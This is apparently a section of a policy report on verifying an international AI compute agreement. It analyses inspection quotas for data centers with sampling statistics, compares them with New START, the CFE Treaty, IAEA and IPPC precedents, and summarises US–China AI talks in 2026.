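But most of this hardware is not yet in place, and AI can change a lot in five years. It is also unclear whether visits would become rare. Each government would need inspectors to confirm that the devices in the other's data centers were genuine, that nobody had opened them and that no chips were running on a cable that bypassed them. A quota might then limit how often inspectors checked the monitoring equipment, and a cheater would have the same reason as before to count the visits left.

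The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids this problem because its continuous on-site verification would have no yearly limit. That is closer to portal monitoring than to a quota, and hosts have accepted a continuous inspector presence only at one or two factories.

### How many sites there would be

A quota of 20 visits could cover 40% of the sites on a list of 50 data centers, but only 0.4% of those on a list of 5,000. Public lists do not show which total is closer to the truth. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located 15% of chips, which leaves about 17 million unlocated.

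The table shows how much the answer depends on site size. For simplicity, it divides the 20.2 million chips among sites of equal size, and the sizes are illustrative. The last column uses a rate from nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly 2.3 per facility, though one visit may include several activities.

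| Chips per site | Sites worldwide | Activities a year at the IAEA's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 202 | About 470 |
| 20,000 | 1,010 | About 2,300 |
| 5,000 | 4,040 | About 9,300 |

New START's quota of 18 inspections a year would cover 9% of the sites in the first row and less than 0.5% of those in the last. The table gives worldwide totals. A treaty between two countries would cover fewer sites, but the twentyfold difference between the first and last rows would remain.

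The last row is plausible. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could join others in a large training run. They expect unrestricted developers to keep such runs in a few big data centers, but governments evading a ban to spread them out. Chips could therefore be less concentrated under a treaty than a survey made beforehand would show. Harack and colleagues plan for checks on small sites as well as large ones.

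Renting computing power makes the list of data centers harder to draw up. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centers outside China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in November 2026. A list of data centers on Chinese soil would leave those chips out. The CFE Treaty counted visits to American regiments in Germany against the American quota, but those regiments belonged to the United States, whereas a rented chip belongs to the company renting it out and may have a different user the next month.

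### Visits that follow an alarm

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University brought together about 60 arms control specialists and students to study its records of past treaties. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The parties' own inspectors checked compliance 95% of the time in treaties between two countries, while inspectors from an international organisation did so 47% of the time in treaties among many countries. International organisations used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did.

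On this basis, they propose a new inspectorate for a treaty with many members. A global monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports, cloud traffic and any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the network detected something unusual, when a member asked, or on routine trips to the largest facilities. They do not specify how many visits inspectors would make.

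The most original idea from Andersson Sundén and colleagues is an automatic right to a challenge inspection, triggered by unusual computing activity. States have rarely demanded such inspections of countries with powerful allies, so the proposal would allow one without anyone having to make an accusation.

The records are limited evidence for continuous monitoring of AI data centers. International bodies such as the IAEA use a lot of remote monitoring, but it may suit nuclear material and underground explosions without suiting AI. The triggers would also need careful setting, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recognise. For illustration, if the network took a weekly reading at each of 200 sites and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the readings, it would produce 52 false alarms a year. With a quota of 18 visits, inspectors could follow up about a third of them. Keeping false alarms within the quota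 would require an error rate below 0.2%, but a trigger set that way would miss more real violations. Even without a stated quota, inspectors would have to decide how many alarms justify a visit.

An automatic trigger also cannot force a country to admit inspectors. In 2022 Russia closed all its New START sites to inspectors under an exemption clause, and an automatic request would not have reopened them. The United States and China have the least need of a powerful ally, so with them the problem the trigger is meant to solve may be smaller than the problem of outright refusal.

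A shortage of qualified inspectors could limit the number of visits before any treaty quota did. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors probably need a senior engineer's expertise to judge whether a register of computing work is accurate, but not to read serial numbers. The shortage would therefore affect plans that require inspectors to understand the work more than plans that require them only to count hardware.

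AI also changes faster than weapons do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put its cycle at 6 to 24 months, so the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for building verification hardware would span at least two cycles and perhaps ten.

### An acceptable amount of doubt

Daley (2026) discusses inspection quotas directly in *Proving the Negative*. He opens with the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept.

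His test case is a US–China agreement under which each side would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it starts. Companies would keep records that show any tampering, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. He doesn't propose a number of visits, which would depend on how often the records raised suspicion and how often the host agreed to a request for access.

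He expects demands for access to lead to further demands. An inspector who learns enough to confirm a training run also learns how quickly a country can put chips to work and where its bottlenecks are, so the host restricts the data. This leaves doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement cite when they ask for a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better analysis speeds up the cycle, because software that can find a violation in a stream of harmless reports can also find other secrets in it.

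For this reason Daley thinks that a stronger monitor may make an agreement harder to reach. He mainly proposes designing the system so that the host can check what the monitoring has collected and kept, but admits it is still conjecture that anyone can do this against a rival state. He also wants experts from both sides to test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions, as scientists did over two decades for the nuclear test ban.

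Daley explains persuasively why negotiations stall, but gives negotiators little help in choosing between ten visits and a hundred. Daley accepts that instruments have known limits and that false-alarm rates can be measured, so calculation can rule out some numbers of visits even if it can't determine the right one.

Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning. To use illustrative numbers again, if inspectors made 18 visits a year to sites chosen at random from 200, there would be about a 2% chance that they visited the site of a 90-day run while it was under way.

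Daley acknowledges that his whole case also depends on both governments wanting an early warning. If one of them believes that a lead in AI would be decisive and lasting, it gains nothing by telling the other what it is doing, and no inspection scheme will change that.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks are still far from any of these designs. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

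When Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the US and China announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments' texts. The passages differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House using "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". Neither mentions inspections, declarations of chips or visits to data centers.

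Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

An incident channel is more limited than an inspection regime, but it raises a similar problem at an earlier stage, because the United States and China would in effect have to negotiate what each side declares. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first need rules obliging its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The channel gives neither government a way to check that the other has reported everything.

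Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. He still saw some value in talks as a way to build confidence.

Bessent described a slightly wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would be closer to the joint technical work that Daley recommends, but they would concern the behaviour of models, not the number of chips.

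Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would find compliance very hard to check, because they could not tell from visiting a command post who had really made a decision the week before. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

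The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in UDN, and prepared it in the same trade talks as the first round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Export controls make it harder to move from these talks to a list of chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while China tries to build its own supply. A declaration with serial numbers would show Washington which restricted chips had reached China anyway, perhaps by what route, and how far the Chinese chip industry had come. Beijing would therefore have good reason to refuse, whatever it thought about the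 dangers of AI. Scher and Thiergart count export controls as helpful to verification because they keep the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must take part. But the controls also give China, the government whose consent matters most to Washington, a reason to keep its list secret.

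## How a cap on site visits limits two-stage counts of AI chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites New START's 18 inspections a year as a "suggestive precedent" for visits to data centers, because the treaty's inspectors counted specific hardware on a small number of highly structured visits. The inspection method may transfer to data centers better than the quota of 18. That many visits could reach about half of Russia's sites under New START in a year, but only 6% of the sites in a country with 300 data centers.

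Suppose a state declares 300 sites with 10,000 chips each, three million in all. These figures are illustrative, as are the later ones about missing chips, false sites and the layout of data centers. Inspectors choose sites at random and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips at each. They want to know how many declared chips are missing in total, and whether any site's declaration is false.

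### Where the error comes from

To estimate the total shortfall, inspectors find the share of missing chips in the sample at each visited site and multiply it by the number of chips declared there. They then average these shortfalls over the visited sites and multiply by 300. *Two-stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a university lecture on surveys, gives the variance of such an estimate, which is the square of its standard error. With q visits to N sites, as in the earlier detection formula, the variance is

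V = N²(1 − q/N) × S²/q + (N/q) × Σ Mᵢ²(1 − mᵢ/Mᵢ) × sᵢ²/mᵢ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of declared sites |
| q | Number of sites that inspectors visit |
| S | Standard deviation of the shortfall from site to site |
| Mᵢ | Number of chips declared at site i |
| mᵢ | Number of chips that inspectors check at site i |
| sᵢ | Standard deviation from chip to chip at site i, where a missing chip scores 1 and a present chip scores 0 |

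A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. Σ means the sum of the expression after it over all N sites. If a share p of the chips at a site is missing, sᵢ² is almost exactly p(1 − p), so it is zero at a site where every chip is present.

The first term comes from the choice of sites. Even if inspectors counted every chip at the sites they visited, a different draw of 18 sites would give a different total. The second term comes from the choice of chips. A different sample of serial numbers from the same 18 sites would also change the estimate, and this term is the average size of that change over all possible draws of sites. *Two-Stage Cluster Sampling Variance Derivation* derives the formula by splitting the variance in this way.

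If inspectors read every chip at the sites they visit, mᵢ equals Mᵢ and the second term is zero. The first term doesn't contain mᵢ, so counting more chips at the visited sites can't reduce it. This remaining term is the formula for a one-stage sample, which *Cluster Sampling* derives by treating each site's total as a single observation. Once a treaty fixes q, inspectors can't get a lower variance with randomly chosen sites and this way of estimating the total.

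S measures how much the shortfalls vary, not how much the sites vary in size. If inspectors ignored the declaration and estimated the number of chips from their counts alone, a mix of large and small data centers would produce a large error even if every declaration were true. In a statistical manual for nuclear inspections, the IAEA (1982) leaves out this kind of error when the operator has measured every item and the inspector compares the two sets of figures item by item. But it warns that the error returns if the operator falsifies some items more than others. A cheating state would almost certainly do that, so S could be large in the cases where the estimate matters most.

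### The floor under the error

Let S be 1,000 chips. With 18 visits and a full count at each, the standard error is

300 × √((1 − 18/300)/18) × 1,000 ≈ 68,600 chips.

With 45 visits, or 15% of the sites, as under the CFE Treaty's rule for later years, it is about 41,200.

A standard deviation of 1,000 can describe very different situations. Suppose five sites are each missing 7,800 of their 10,000 chips and the declarations for the other 295 are accurate. The total shortfall is 39,000, which is less than the standard error of 69,000 from 18 visits. If instead half the sites are missing 2,000 chips each and the other half none, S is again about 1,000, but the shortfall is 300,000. Even with an error of 69,000, inspectors would still be sure that a great many chips were missing.

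The next table shows how little extra counting helps in the first situation.

| Chips checked at each site | Standard error, 18 visits | Standard error, 45 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,300 | 47,700 |
| 10 | 69,600 | 41,900 |
| 100 | 68,700 | 41,300 |
| 10,000 (all) | 68,600 | 41,200 |

Reading all 10,000 chips at each site instead of ten takes a thousand times as much work and reduces the error by 1.5%, while raising the number of visits from 18 to 45 reduces it by 40%. Extra reading helps more when sites have partial shortfalls, because sampling chips at each of those sites adds error. In that case, with 18 visits, reading 100 chips per site instead of ten would lower the standard error from about 93,300 to 71,500, close to the minimum for that number of visits.

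The first term also dominates in ordinary surveys. The lecture estimates a total over 6,194 schools from a sample of 38 school districts and at most two schools in each. Its standard error is 612,674 with both terms and 612,593 with the first term alone. Many statistical packages therefore leave out the second term. The first term is especially large here because the school districts differ a lot in size, but the chip example shows that it can dominate even when every site is the same size.

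The formula is also hard to use because inspectors don't know S and have to estimate it from the sites they visit. With five false sites among 300, there is a 73% chance that 18 visits miss all five. The inspectors would then find no shortfall at any site they visited, and would calculate a total shortfall of zero with a standard error of zero, as if they knew exactly how many of the three million chips were present.

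As with New START's missiles, a year of inspections that finds no violations can only set an upper limit on how many there are. After 18 clean visits, up to 44 of the 300 sites could still be false at 95% confidence. After 45 clean visits, the limit falls to 17.

### A sample without the sites

The floor exists because inspectors choose sites first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could draw such a sample from the whole list of three million serial numbers, regardless of where the chips are.

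If 39,000 of the three million chips were missing, a random sample of 299 chips would give a standard error of about 19,700 chips. That is less than a third of the error from counting all 180,000 chips at 18 sites. The sample would also have a 98% chance of including at least one missing chip, wherever the host had taken them from.

Those 299 chips would be spread over about 189 sites, so inspectors capped at 18 visits could not check them all in person. The cap therefore limits inspectors far more than the number of chips they read would suggest.

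Avellar and Grunewald list a method that needs no site visit, which they call random return requests. The authorities would ask the holders of particular chips to send them back at short notice. They rate the method as highly effective and less invasive than an on-site inspection, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. A government that insisted on few site visits might still accept a few hundred return requests a year, since they would bring no foreign inspectors into its buildings. But it would lose the use of those chips for a while and have to trust the other side not to learn too much from examining them.

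### How many serial numbers to read

Inspectors also want to know whether any site's declaration is false. Suppose 1% of the chips on a site's list are missing. By the simple detection formula used earlier, the probability that n random checks include none of the missing chips is 0.99ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

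The size of the site makes little difference to the number of chips inspectors need to check. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention, gives the number of plants or fruits border inspectors should examine in a shipment that may contain pests. Its table of sample sizes applies equally well to chip serial numbers.

| Chips at the site | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a 1% shortfall |
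|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 298 |

The IAEA's approximate formula, used earlier to find the number of sites to visit, gives 296 checks for the site with 10,000 chips, two away from the exact number. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the formula is never more than three items away from an exact calculation in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

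A 1% shortfall is 100 chips at the middle site in the table and 1,000 at the largest. If 100 missing chips matter wherever they are, inspectors at the largest site need to detect a shortfall of 0.1%, which takes 2,950 checks according to the same IPPC table. The IPPC raises this problem for shipments of different sizes and suggests setting the limit as a number of infested items per shipment. Inspectors following the IAEA's manual similarly start from an amount of nuclear material and work out how many items the operator would have to remove to obtain it. In one of the manual's examples, the operator would have to take 75 items of 20 kilograms each from a store of 12,000 to obtain 1,500 kilograms of uranium, and inspectors would need to check 470 items.

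At the reading speed assumed earlier, a team of ten would need about 15 minutes for 299 checks and slightly more than a working day for a full count of 10,000 chips. But that 15 minutes doesn't include the time to walk between the 299 chips, which must come from all over the building.

Inspectors could save time by reading every chip in a few racks, but they could easily miss chips that were all removed from one rack. Suppose the site has 100 racks of 100 chips, and the host has sold the contents of one rack and filled it with dummies. Three racks chosen at random contain 300 chips but have only a 3% chance of including the rack of dummies. The IPPC warns that clustering of infested units always makes them harder to find, but says the effect is usually small for plant pests. It could be very large for chips, since removing a whole rack would be easier for a smuggler than taking one chip from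 each of a hundred.

### Dummies and repairs

The figure of 299 assumes that inspectors recognise every missing chip they check. In the IPPC's tables, the number of checks rises to 373 if inspectors recognise 80% of the false items they examine, and to 598 if they recognise half.

These larger samples help only if each false item has an independent chance of passing inspection. Identical replicas, like the dummy servers in the 2026 smuggling indictment, would probably either all pass or all fail. If the replicas were good enough, checking 598 would be no better than checking one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically probe the equipment to see whether it works, and examine labels and serial-number stickers for signs of tampering. A small sample leaves time for this. At five minutes per chip, ten people could check 299 chips in about two and a half hours, but 10,000 chips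 would take them more than ten working days.

The opposite problem is that an honest site may have chips away for repair, and the calculation treats one missing chip as a discovery. If 0.5% of the chips at every honest site were absent for innocent reasons, inspectors making 299 checks at each site would find at least one absence at 78% of them. A fully compliant country would therefore have to explain missing chips after about 14 of the 18 visits.

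The host could deal with this by logging every chip that leaves for repair, with its serial number and destination, so that inspectors treat only unlogged absences as suspicious. Inspectors would need some way to check the log, since otherwise a cheating host would write the missing chips into it. Alternatively, they could read more chips and ignore a small number of absences. To tell an honest site with 0.5% of its chips absent from a cheating one with 1.5% absent, they could read 1,100 chips and object if ten or more were missing. With that rule, they would wrongly accuse an honest site about 5% of the time and miss a cheating one about 3% of the time. Ten people could do the reading in about an hour.

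Inspectors can make each visit to a data center quite reliable with a few hours of work, and the cap on visits does not prevent this.

### What 18 visits can find

Suppose five of the 300 sites are each missing 1% of their chips. If inspectors visit 18 sites and make 299 checks at each, they have about a 26% chance of detecting at least one of the five. Counting every chip at those 18 sites raises the chance only to 27%, while visiting 36 sites with 299 checks at each raises it to 46%.

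The 27% is the chance that at least one of the 18 visits goes to a false site, and more counting at the visited sites cannot raise it. The next table gives the chance of detection for other shortfalls and numbers of checks, always with 18 visits and five false sites.

| Chips missing at each false site | 1 check per visit | 30 checks | 299 checks | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 8% | 26% | 27% |
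| 10% | 3% | 26% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 14% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

If the host has removed a tenth of the chips at a site, even 30 checks come close to the ceiling. A shortfall of 1% at five sites is only 500 chips out of three million, and a government seems unlikely to risk a treaty for so few. Larger violations are more realistic, and inspectors could read far fewer than 299 serial numbers and still be almost as likely to detect them. Small samples would also make the visits less intrusive, which might help negotiators obtain more visits.

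### How a cheat would respond

A government that knows inspectors can visit only 18 sites can choose how many sites to divert chips from. Suppose it wants to divert 5,000 chips in total.

| Where the 5,000 missing chips came from | Chance of detection, 299 checks per visit | Chance of detection, 1 check per visit |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 5,000 missing | 6% | 3% |
| Five sites, 1,000 missing at each | 27% | 3% |
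| Fifty sites, 100 missing at each | 96% | 3% |

With 299 checks at each visit, the government is least likely to be caught by taking all the chips from one site, which has only a 6% chance of being visited. Random site selection is therefore worst at detecting the easiest way to hide chips.

Under a site quota, inspectors cannot sample every data center, so a government can put the whole violation where they are unlikely to go. At a nuclear plant, inspectors can prevent this by sampling every group of items. The IAEA's manual gives the example of a plant with seven groups, where inspectors take from each group a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion if all the missing material came from that group. The manual compares three ways the operator could divide the removals among the groups. The chance of missing the diversion is between 4% and 5% in all three, so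 the operator gains little by choosing one over another.

Some cheating is hard to concentrate like this. If a government needed the diverted chips to train a model in secret, 5,000 might be too few, and taking 50,000 would require emptying at least five sites of this size. The larger the diversion a treaty has to catch, the more sites the cheat must use, and the more likely 18 visits are to detect it. Negotiators therefore have a reason to agree early on how many missing chips would matter.

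### One item per visit

New START let a team open one deployed missile at each base. The right-hand column of the last table shows the effect of a similar limit on chips. The chance of detection is about 3% however the government spreads its violation, because inspectors can check only 18 random chips from a list of three million.

The limit mattered less for missiles because a country has only a few hundred of them and one missile can hold several extra warheads. Opening ten missiles in an illustrative force of 500 checks 2% of them. If 5% of the missiles were overloaded, those ten openings would have a 40% chance of detecting it. For 18 single-chip checks to have the same chance, about 2.8% of all the chips would have to be missing. That is 84,000 chips, most of a year's supply for a very large data center.

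New START's limit also had a physical reason, because the host had to remove a missile's cover to expose its warheads. Reading a chip's serial number is much less trouble, and a data center operator is more likely to object to inspectors walking among the racks. Negotiators might therefore offer a compromise that lets inspectors name one rack at each visit and read the serial number of every chip in it.

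For a site with 100 racks of 100 chips, how useful that offer is depends on how the host removes chips. Suppose again that five sites are each missing 1% of their chips. If the missing chips came from all over each building, 18 single-rack visits would have about an 18% chance of detection, compared with 26% for 299 scattered checks per visit. If the host had emptied one rack at each of the five sites, the chance would be 0.3%, the same as for checking a single chip per visit. A host that planned to cheat would therefore accept the single-rack rule and empty a rack. Inspectors would do better to ask for 30 chips scattered across the building than for 100 in one rack, because the scattered sample would give an 8% chance of detection however the host had arranged the missing chips within each site.

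Checking only one item per visit does less harm when estimating a total. In the example with five nearly empty sites, reading one chip at each of 18 sites gave a standard error of 78,300, compared with 68,600 for a full count at those sites. The difference is this small only because the 295 truthful sites add no error of their own, and both standard errors are too large for the estimates to be of much use.

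### Flat and proportional quotas as the list grows

Data centers are being built quickly, so a quota that suits 300 sites may have to cover many more. The next table compares a flat quota of 18 visits a year with a proportional quota of 15%. It assumes 10,000 chips at each site, a full count at every visit and a standard deviation of 1,000 chips between sites. The last column gives the chance of visiting at least one of five false sites.

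| Quota | Declared sites | Visits a year | Standard error, as a share of declared chips | Chance of reaching a false site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 300 | 18 | 2.3% | 27% |
| Flat | 1,000 | 18 | 2.3% | 9% |
| Flat | 3,000 | 18 | 2.3% | 3% |
| Proportional | 300 | 45 | 1.4% | 56% |
| Proportional | 1,000 | 150 | 0.8% | 56% |
| Proportional | 3,000 | 450 | 0.4% | 56% |

The precision of a total depends mainly on the number of visits, but the chance of finding a fixed number of false sites depends on the fraction of sites that inspectors visit. As the list grows under the flat quota, the relative precision of the total therefore stays the same while the chance of finding the five false sites falls sharply. Under the proportional quota, that chance stays the same and the estimate becomes more precise.

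If New START's 18 annual visits all went to different sites on Russia's list of 35, and five of those sites were false, the chance of reaching at least one false site would be 98%. With five false sites on a list of 300, it would be 27%. The shorter list would improve the estimate of the average shortfall per site only moderately, reducing the standard error from 229 chips to 164. Anyone who proposes 18 data center visits a year because that number worked for New START is relying on the fact that Russia's list was short.

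The flat quota's standard error stays at 2.3% of the total number of chips, but that total grows with the number of sites. In chips, the error rises from 68,600 with 300 sites to about 705,000 with 3,000. If the agreement is meant to prevent a secret training run that needs a certain number of chips, the error in chips matters more than the percentage.

The IPPC's standard appears to favour the flat quota, because it warns that inspecting a fixed proportion of each shipment gives inconsistent results. If a tenth of the items are infested and inspectors examine 2% of the shipment, they have a 19% chance of finding an infested item in a shipment of 100 and an 88% chance in a shipment of 1,000. A fixed sample of about 28 items gives a 95% chance for almost any large shipment. For the same reason, 299 checks suit a data center of nearly any size.

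But in its example, the IPPC assumes that larger shipments contain more infested items, which is reasonable for insects on fruit. For a list of data centers, it is safer to assume a fixed number of false sites, which favours a quota proportional to the length of the list.

### The price of a proportional quota

A proportional quota is burdensome for the host. With 3,000 sites, 15% means 450 visits a year, or nearly nine a week. No host has accepted that many declared-site inspections by right in peacetime; the Soviet Union's CFE quota for a later year would have come to 137. Under a flat quota of 18 visits a year, inspectors would visit each site once every 167 years on average.

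The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two types for its lower-risk categories of chemical plant. In a calendar year, a country must accept at most three inspections plus 5% of its declared plant sites, or 20 inspections if that is fewer. A country with 300 sites would have a quota of 18. The quota reaches 20 at 340 sites and stays there. Applied to data centers, this formula would limit the number of visits a host had to accept, but the share of sites that inspectors could visit would fall as the list grew.

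*Developing a System Evaluation Methodology for a Warhead Monitoring System*, by Chen, Dale and colleagues from four US national laboratories, simulates a small regime in which inspectors visit a very high share of sites. The simulated country has 2,000 nuclear warheads at eight bases and one maintenance site. Inspectors make 12 random visits a year, more than one per site on average, and check at least 30% of the storage areas on each visit. The researchers added up to 100 undeclared warheads at random and followed the inspections for 24 months.

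The simulated inspectors were likely to find an undeclared warhead within their first few visits, even when few such warheads existed. Estimating the total took longer. In one run with 56 undeclared warheads, the inspectors found none in the early inspections, so the estimate was zero, and it began to approach the true number only after about a year.

The regime had two advantages that data center inspectors would lack. First, it had only nine sites. Inspectors would have to make 400 visits a year to cover 300 data centers at the same rate per site. Second, the simulation placed the undeclared warheads at random, while a cheater would probably have put them where inspectors were least likely to look. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging performance against deliberate cheating requires game theory.

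## How quota rules constrain stratified samples

Inspectors who pick 18 of 300 data centers entirely at random are as likely to pick a small server hall as a giant campus. Suppose that 20 of the sites hold 100,000 chips each and the other 280 hold 5,000 each, for a total of 3.4 million chips. (The site and chip figures here and in the examples below are illustrative.) The large sites have 59% of the chips, but a random draw of 18 sites has a 28% chance of including none of them. Inspectors can avoid this by sorting the sites into strata by size, drawing a separate random sample from each stratum and adding up the estimates.

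Inspectors could also sort sites by risk. *Determining the frequency and intensity of inspections*, a law journal article on declared facilities, argues for choosing sites by the risk they pose to the purpose of the agreement, because routine inspection of every facility could weaken the regime's ability to detect violations. For chips, size is a reasonable first measure of risk, because a large site could lose more chips and inspectors know its declared size before their first visit.

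### Dividing the visits

If inspectors read enough serial numbers at each site for the error from reading only some of them to be small, the variance of the estimated total shortfall is

V = Σ Nₕ²Sₕ²(1/qₕ − 1/Nₕ)

where Nₕ is the number of sites in stratum h, qₕ is the number of visits to it, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the shortfall among its sites. One more visit to a stratum reduces V by Nₕ²Sₕ²/(qₕ(qₕ + 1)), so each further visit to the same stratum achieves less than the one before. Inspectors should therefore move visits to wherever the next one would achieve most, until it would achieve about the same everywhere. That happens when qₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ. Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, though Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, also credit a 1923 paper by Tchuprov.

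Suppose the standard deviation of missing chips per site is 5,000 among the 20 large sites and 300 among the 280 small ones. One large site missing about 22,400 chips would produce the 5,000 if the other 19 were complete, and one small site missing all its chips would produce the 300. NₕSₕ, the number of sites times the standard deviation, is then 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 for the large sites and 280 × 300 = 84,000 for the small ones. The large sites should get 100/184 of the 18 visits, or 9.8, and the small ones 8.2.

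Inspectors can't make 9.8 visits, so the allocation has to be in whole numbers. According to *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020), the usual practice is to round and then adjust until the numbers add up, which doesn't always give the best split. An exact method that Wright published in 2017 does, and it is equivalent to how the United States divides seats in Congress among the states. In the example, giving the last of the 18 visits to a tenth large site reduces the variance by 111 million, while giving it to a ninth small site reduces it by 98 million, so the best split is ten large sites and eight small ones.

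| Visits to large sites | Visits to small sites | Standard error (chips) | Chance of visiting any given large site | Chance of visiting any given small site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 99,400 | 5% | 6% |
| 4 | 14 | 49,800 | 20% | 5% |
| 7 | 11 | 39,300 | 35% | 4% |
| 10 | 8 | 36,800 | 50% | 3% |
| 14 | 4 | 44,200 | 70% | 1% |

Without strata, the standard error of 18 random visits would be at least 88,700. Grouping the sites and dividing the visits between the groups in the best way cuts it to 36,800. A treaty that fixed the split at four and 14 would raise it to 49,800. Small departures from the best split add little error, though, and nine visits to each group would give 37,000.

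Inspectors have to guess the standard deviations in advance, probably from baseline inspections. If the large sites' standard deviation were 1,000 chips instead of 5,000, a split of four and 14 would be nearly the best, with a standard error of 23,600.

### How many strata 18 visits allow

Eighteen visits allow at most nine strata, because inspectors have to visit at least two sites in a stratum to estimate how much the shortfall varies within it. *Stratified Sampling* (2025), a university lecture on surveys, sets the same minimum. This limits how finely inspectors can divide sites by size, owner, region and type of chip, though they might want many strata.

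With nine strata, each gets exactly two visits, which leaves none to allocate by the Neyman rule. Two visits also give a poor estimate of the variation within a stratum, because two complete sites would produce an estimated standard deviation of zero. Inspectors could use more strata with one visit each and combine neighbouring strata when they calculate the error, but this usually overstates it.

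Separate quotas reduce the number of strata possible for each type of site. With at least two visits per stratum, New START's ten Type One visits would allow five strata of bases with deployed weapons, and its eight Type Two visits would allow four strata of other sites. If a treaty gave AI training centers a quota of three visits, they could not be divided into strata.

### Sites that inspectors visit every year

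The Neyman rule sometimes assigns more visits to a stratum than it has sites. Suppose six campuses hold 250,000 chips each and 294 other sites hold 5,000 each. If the standard deviation is 30,000 chips among the campuses and 300 among the rest, the rule assigns 12 of the 18 visits to the six campuses.

The standard remedy is to visit all six and divide the remaining 12 visits among the other strata by the same rule. This can push another stratum over its limit, so inspectors have to repeat the check. In an artificial example with 20 strata, Wesołowski and colleagues needed three rounds to find the four strata that should be visited in full. They also proved that this procedure, which survey statisticians already used widely, gives the smallest possible variance.

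Visiting all six campuses gives a standard error of 24,900 chips. If inspectors skipped one campus and visited a small site instead, the error would rise to 40,600. Visiting all six also lets inspectors check half of the declared chips every year.

The drawback is that few visits remain for the other sites. The next table assumes 300 sites and 18 visits, with five false declarations among the sites that inspectors do not visit every year.

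| Sites visited every year | Visits left for the rest | Average years between visits to each other site | Chance of reaching a false site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17 | 27% |
| 6 | 12 | 25 | 19% |
| 12 | 6 | 48 | 10% |
| 16 | 2 | 142 | 3% |

Inspecting the same sites every year gives a good estimate of most of a country's chips, but it makes cheating easier at the small sites. A host could work out which sites these are and keep the annually inspected ones fully compliant.

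### Separate quotas by type of site

START I and New START divided their yearly totals into sub-quotas, or separate limits for particular types of visit. New START's sub-quotas of ten and eight happen to match the best split in the two-stratum example, but its negotiators did not derive them from standard deviations.

Fixed sub-quotas reduce precision most when the list of data centers changes after the treaty is signed. If the number of large data centers grew from 20 to 60, the best split of 18 visits would become 14 to large data centers and four to the rest, with a standard error of 81,700 chips. If the treaty still required ten and eight, the standard error would be 91,400, and if it required four and 14, it would be 146,600.

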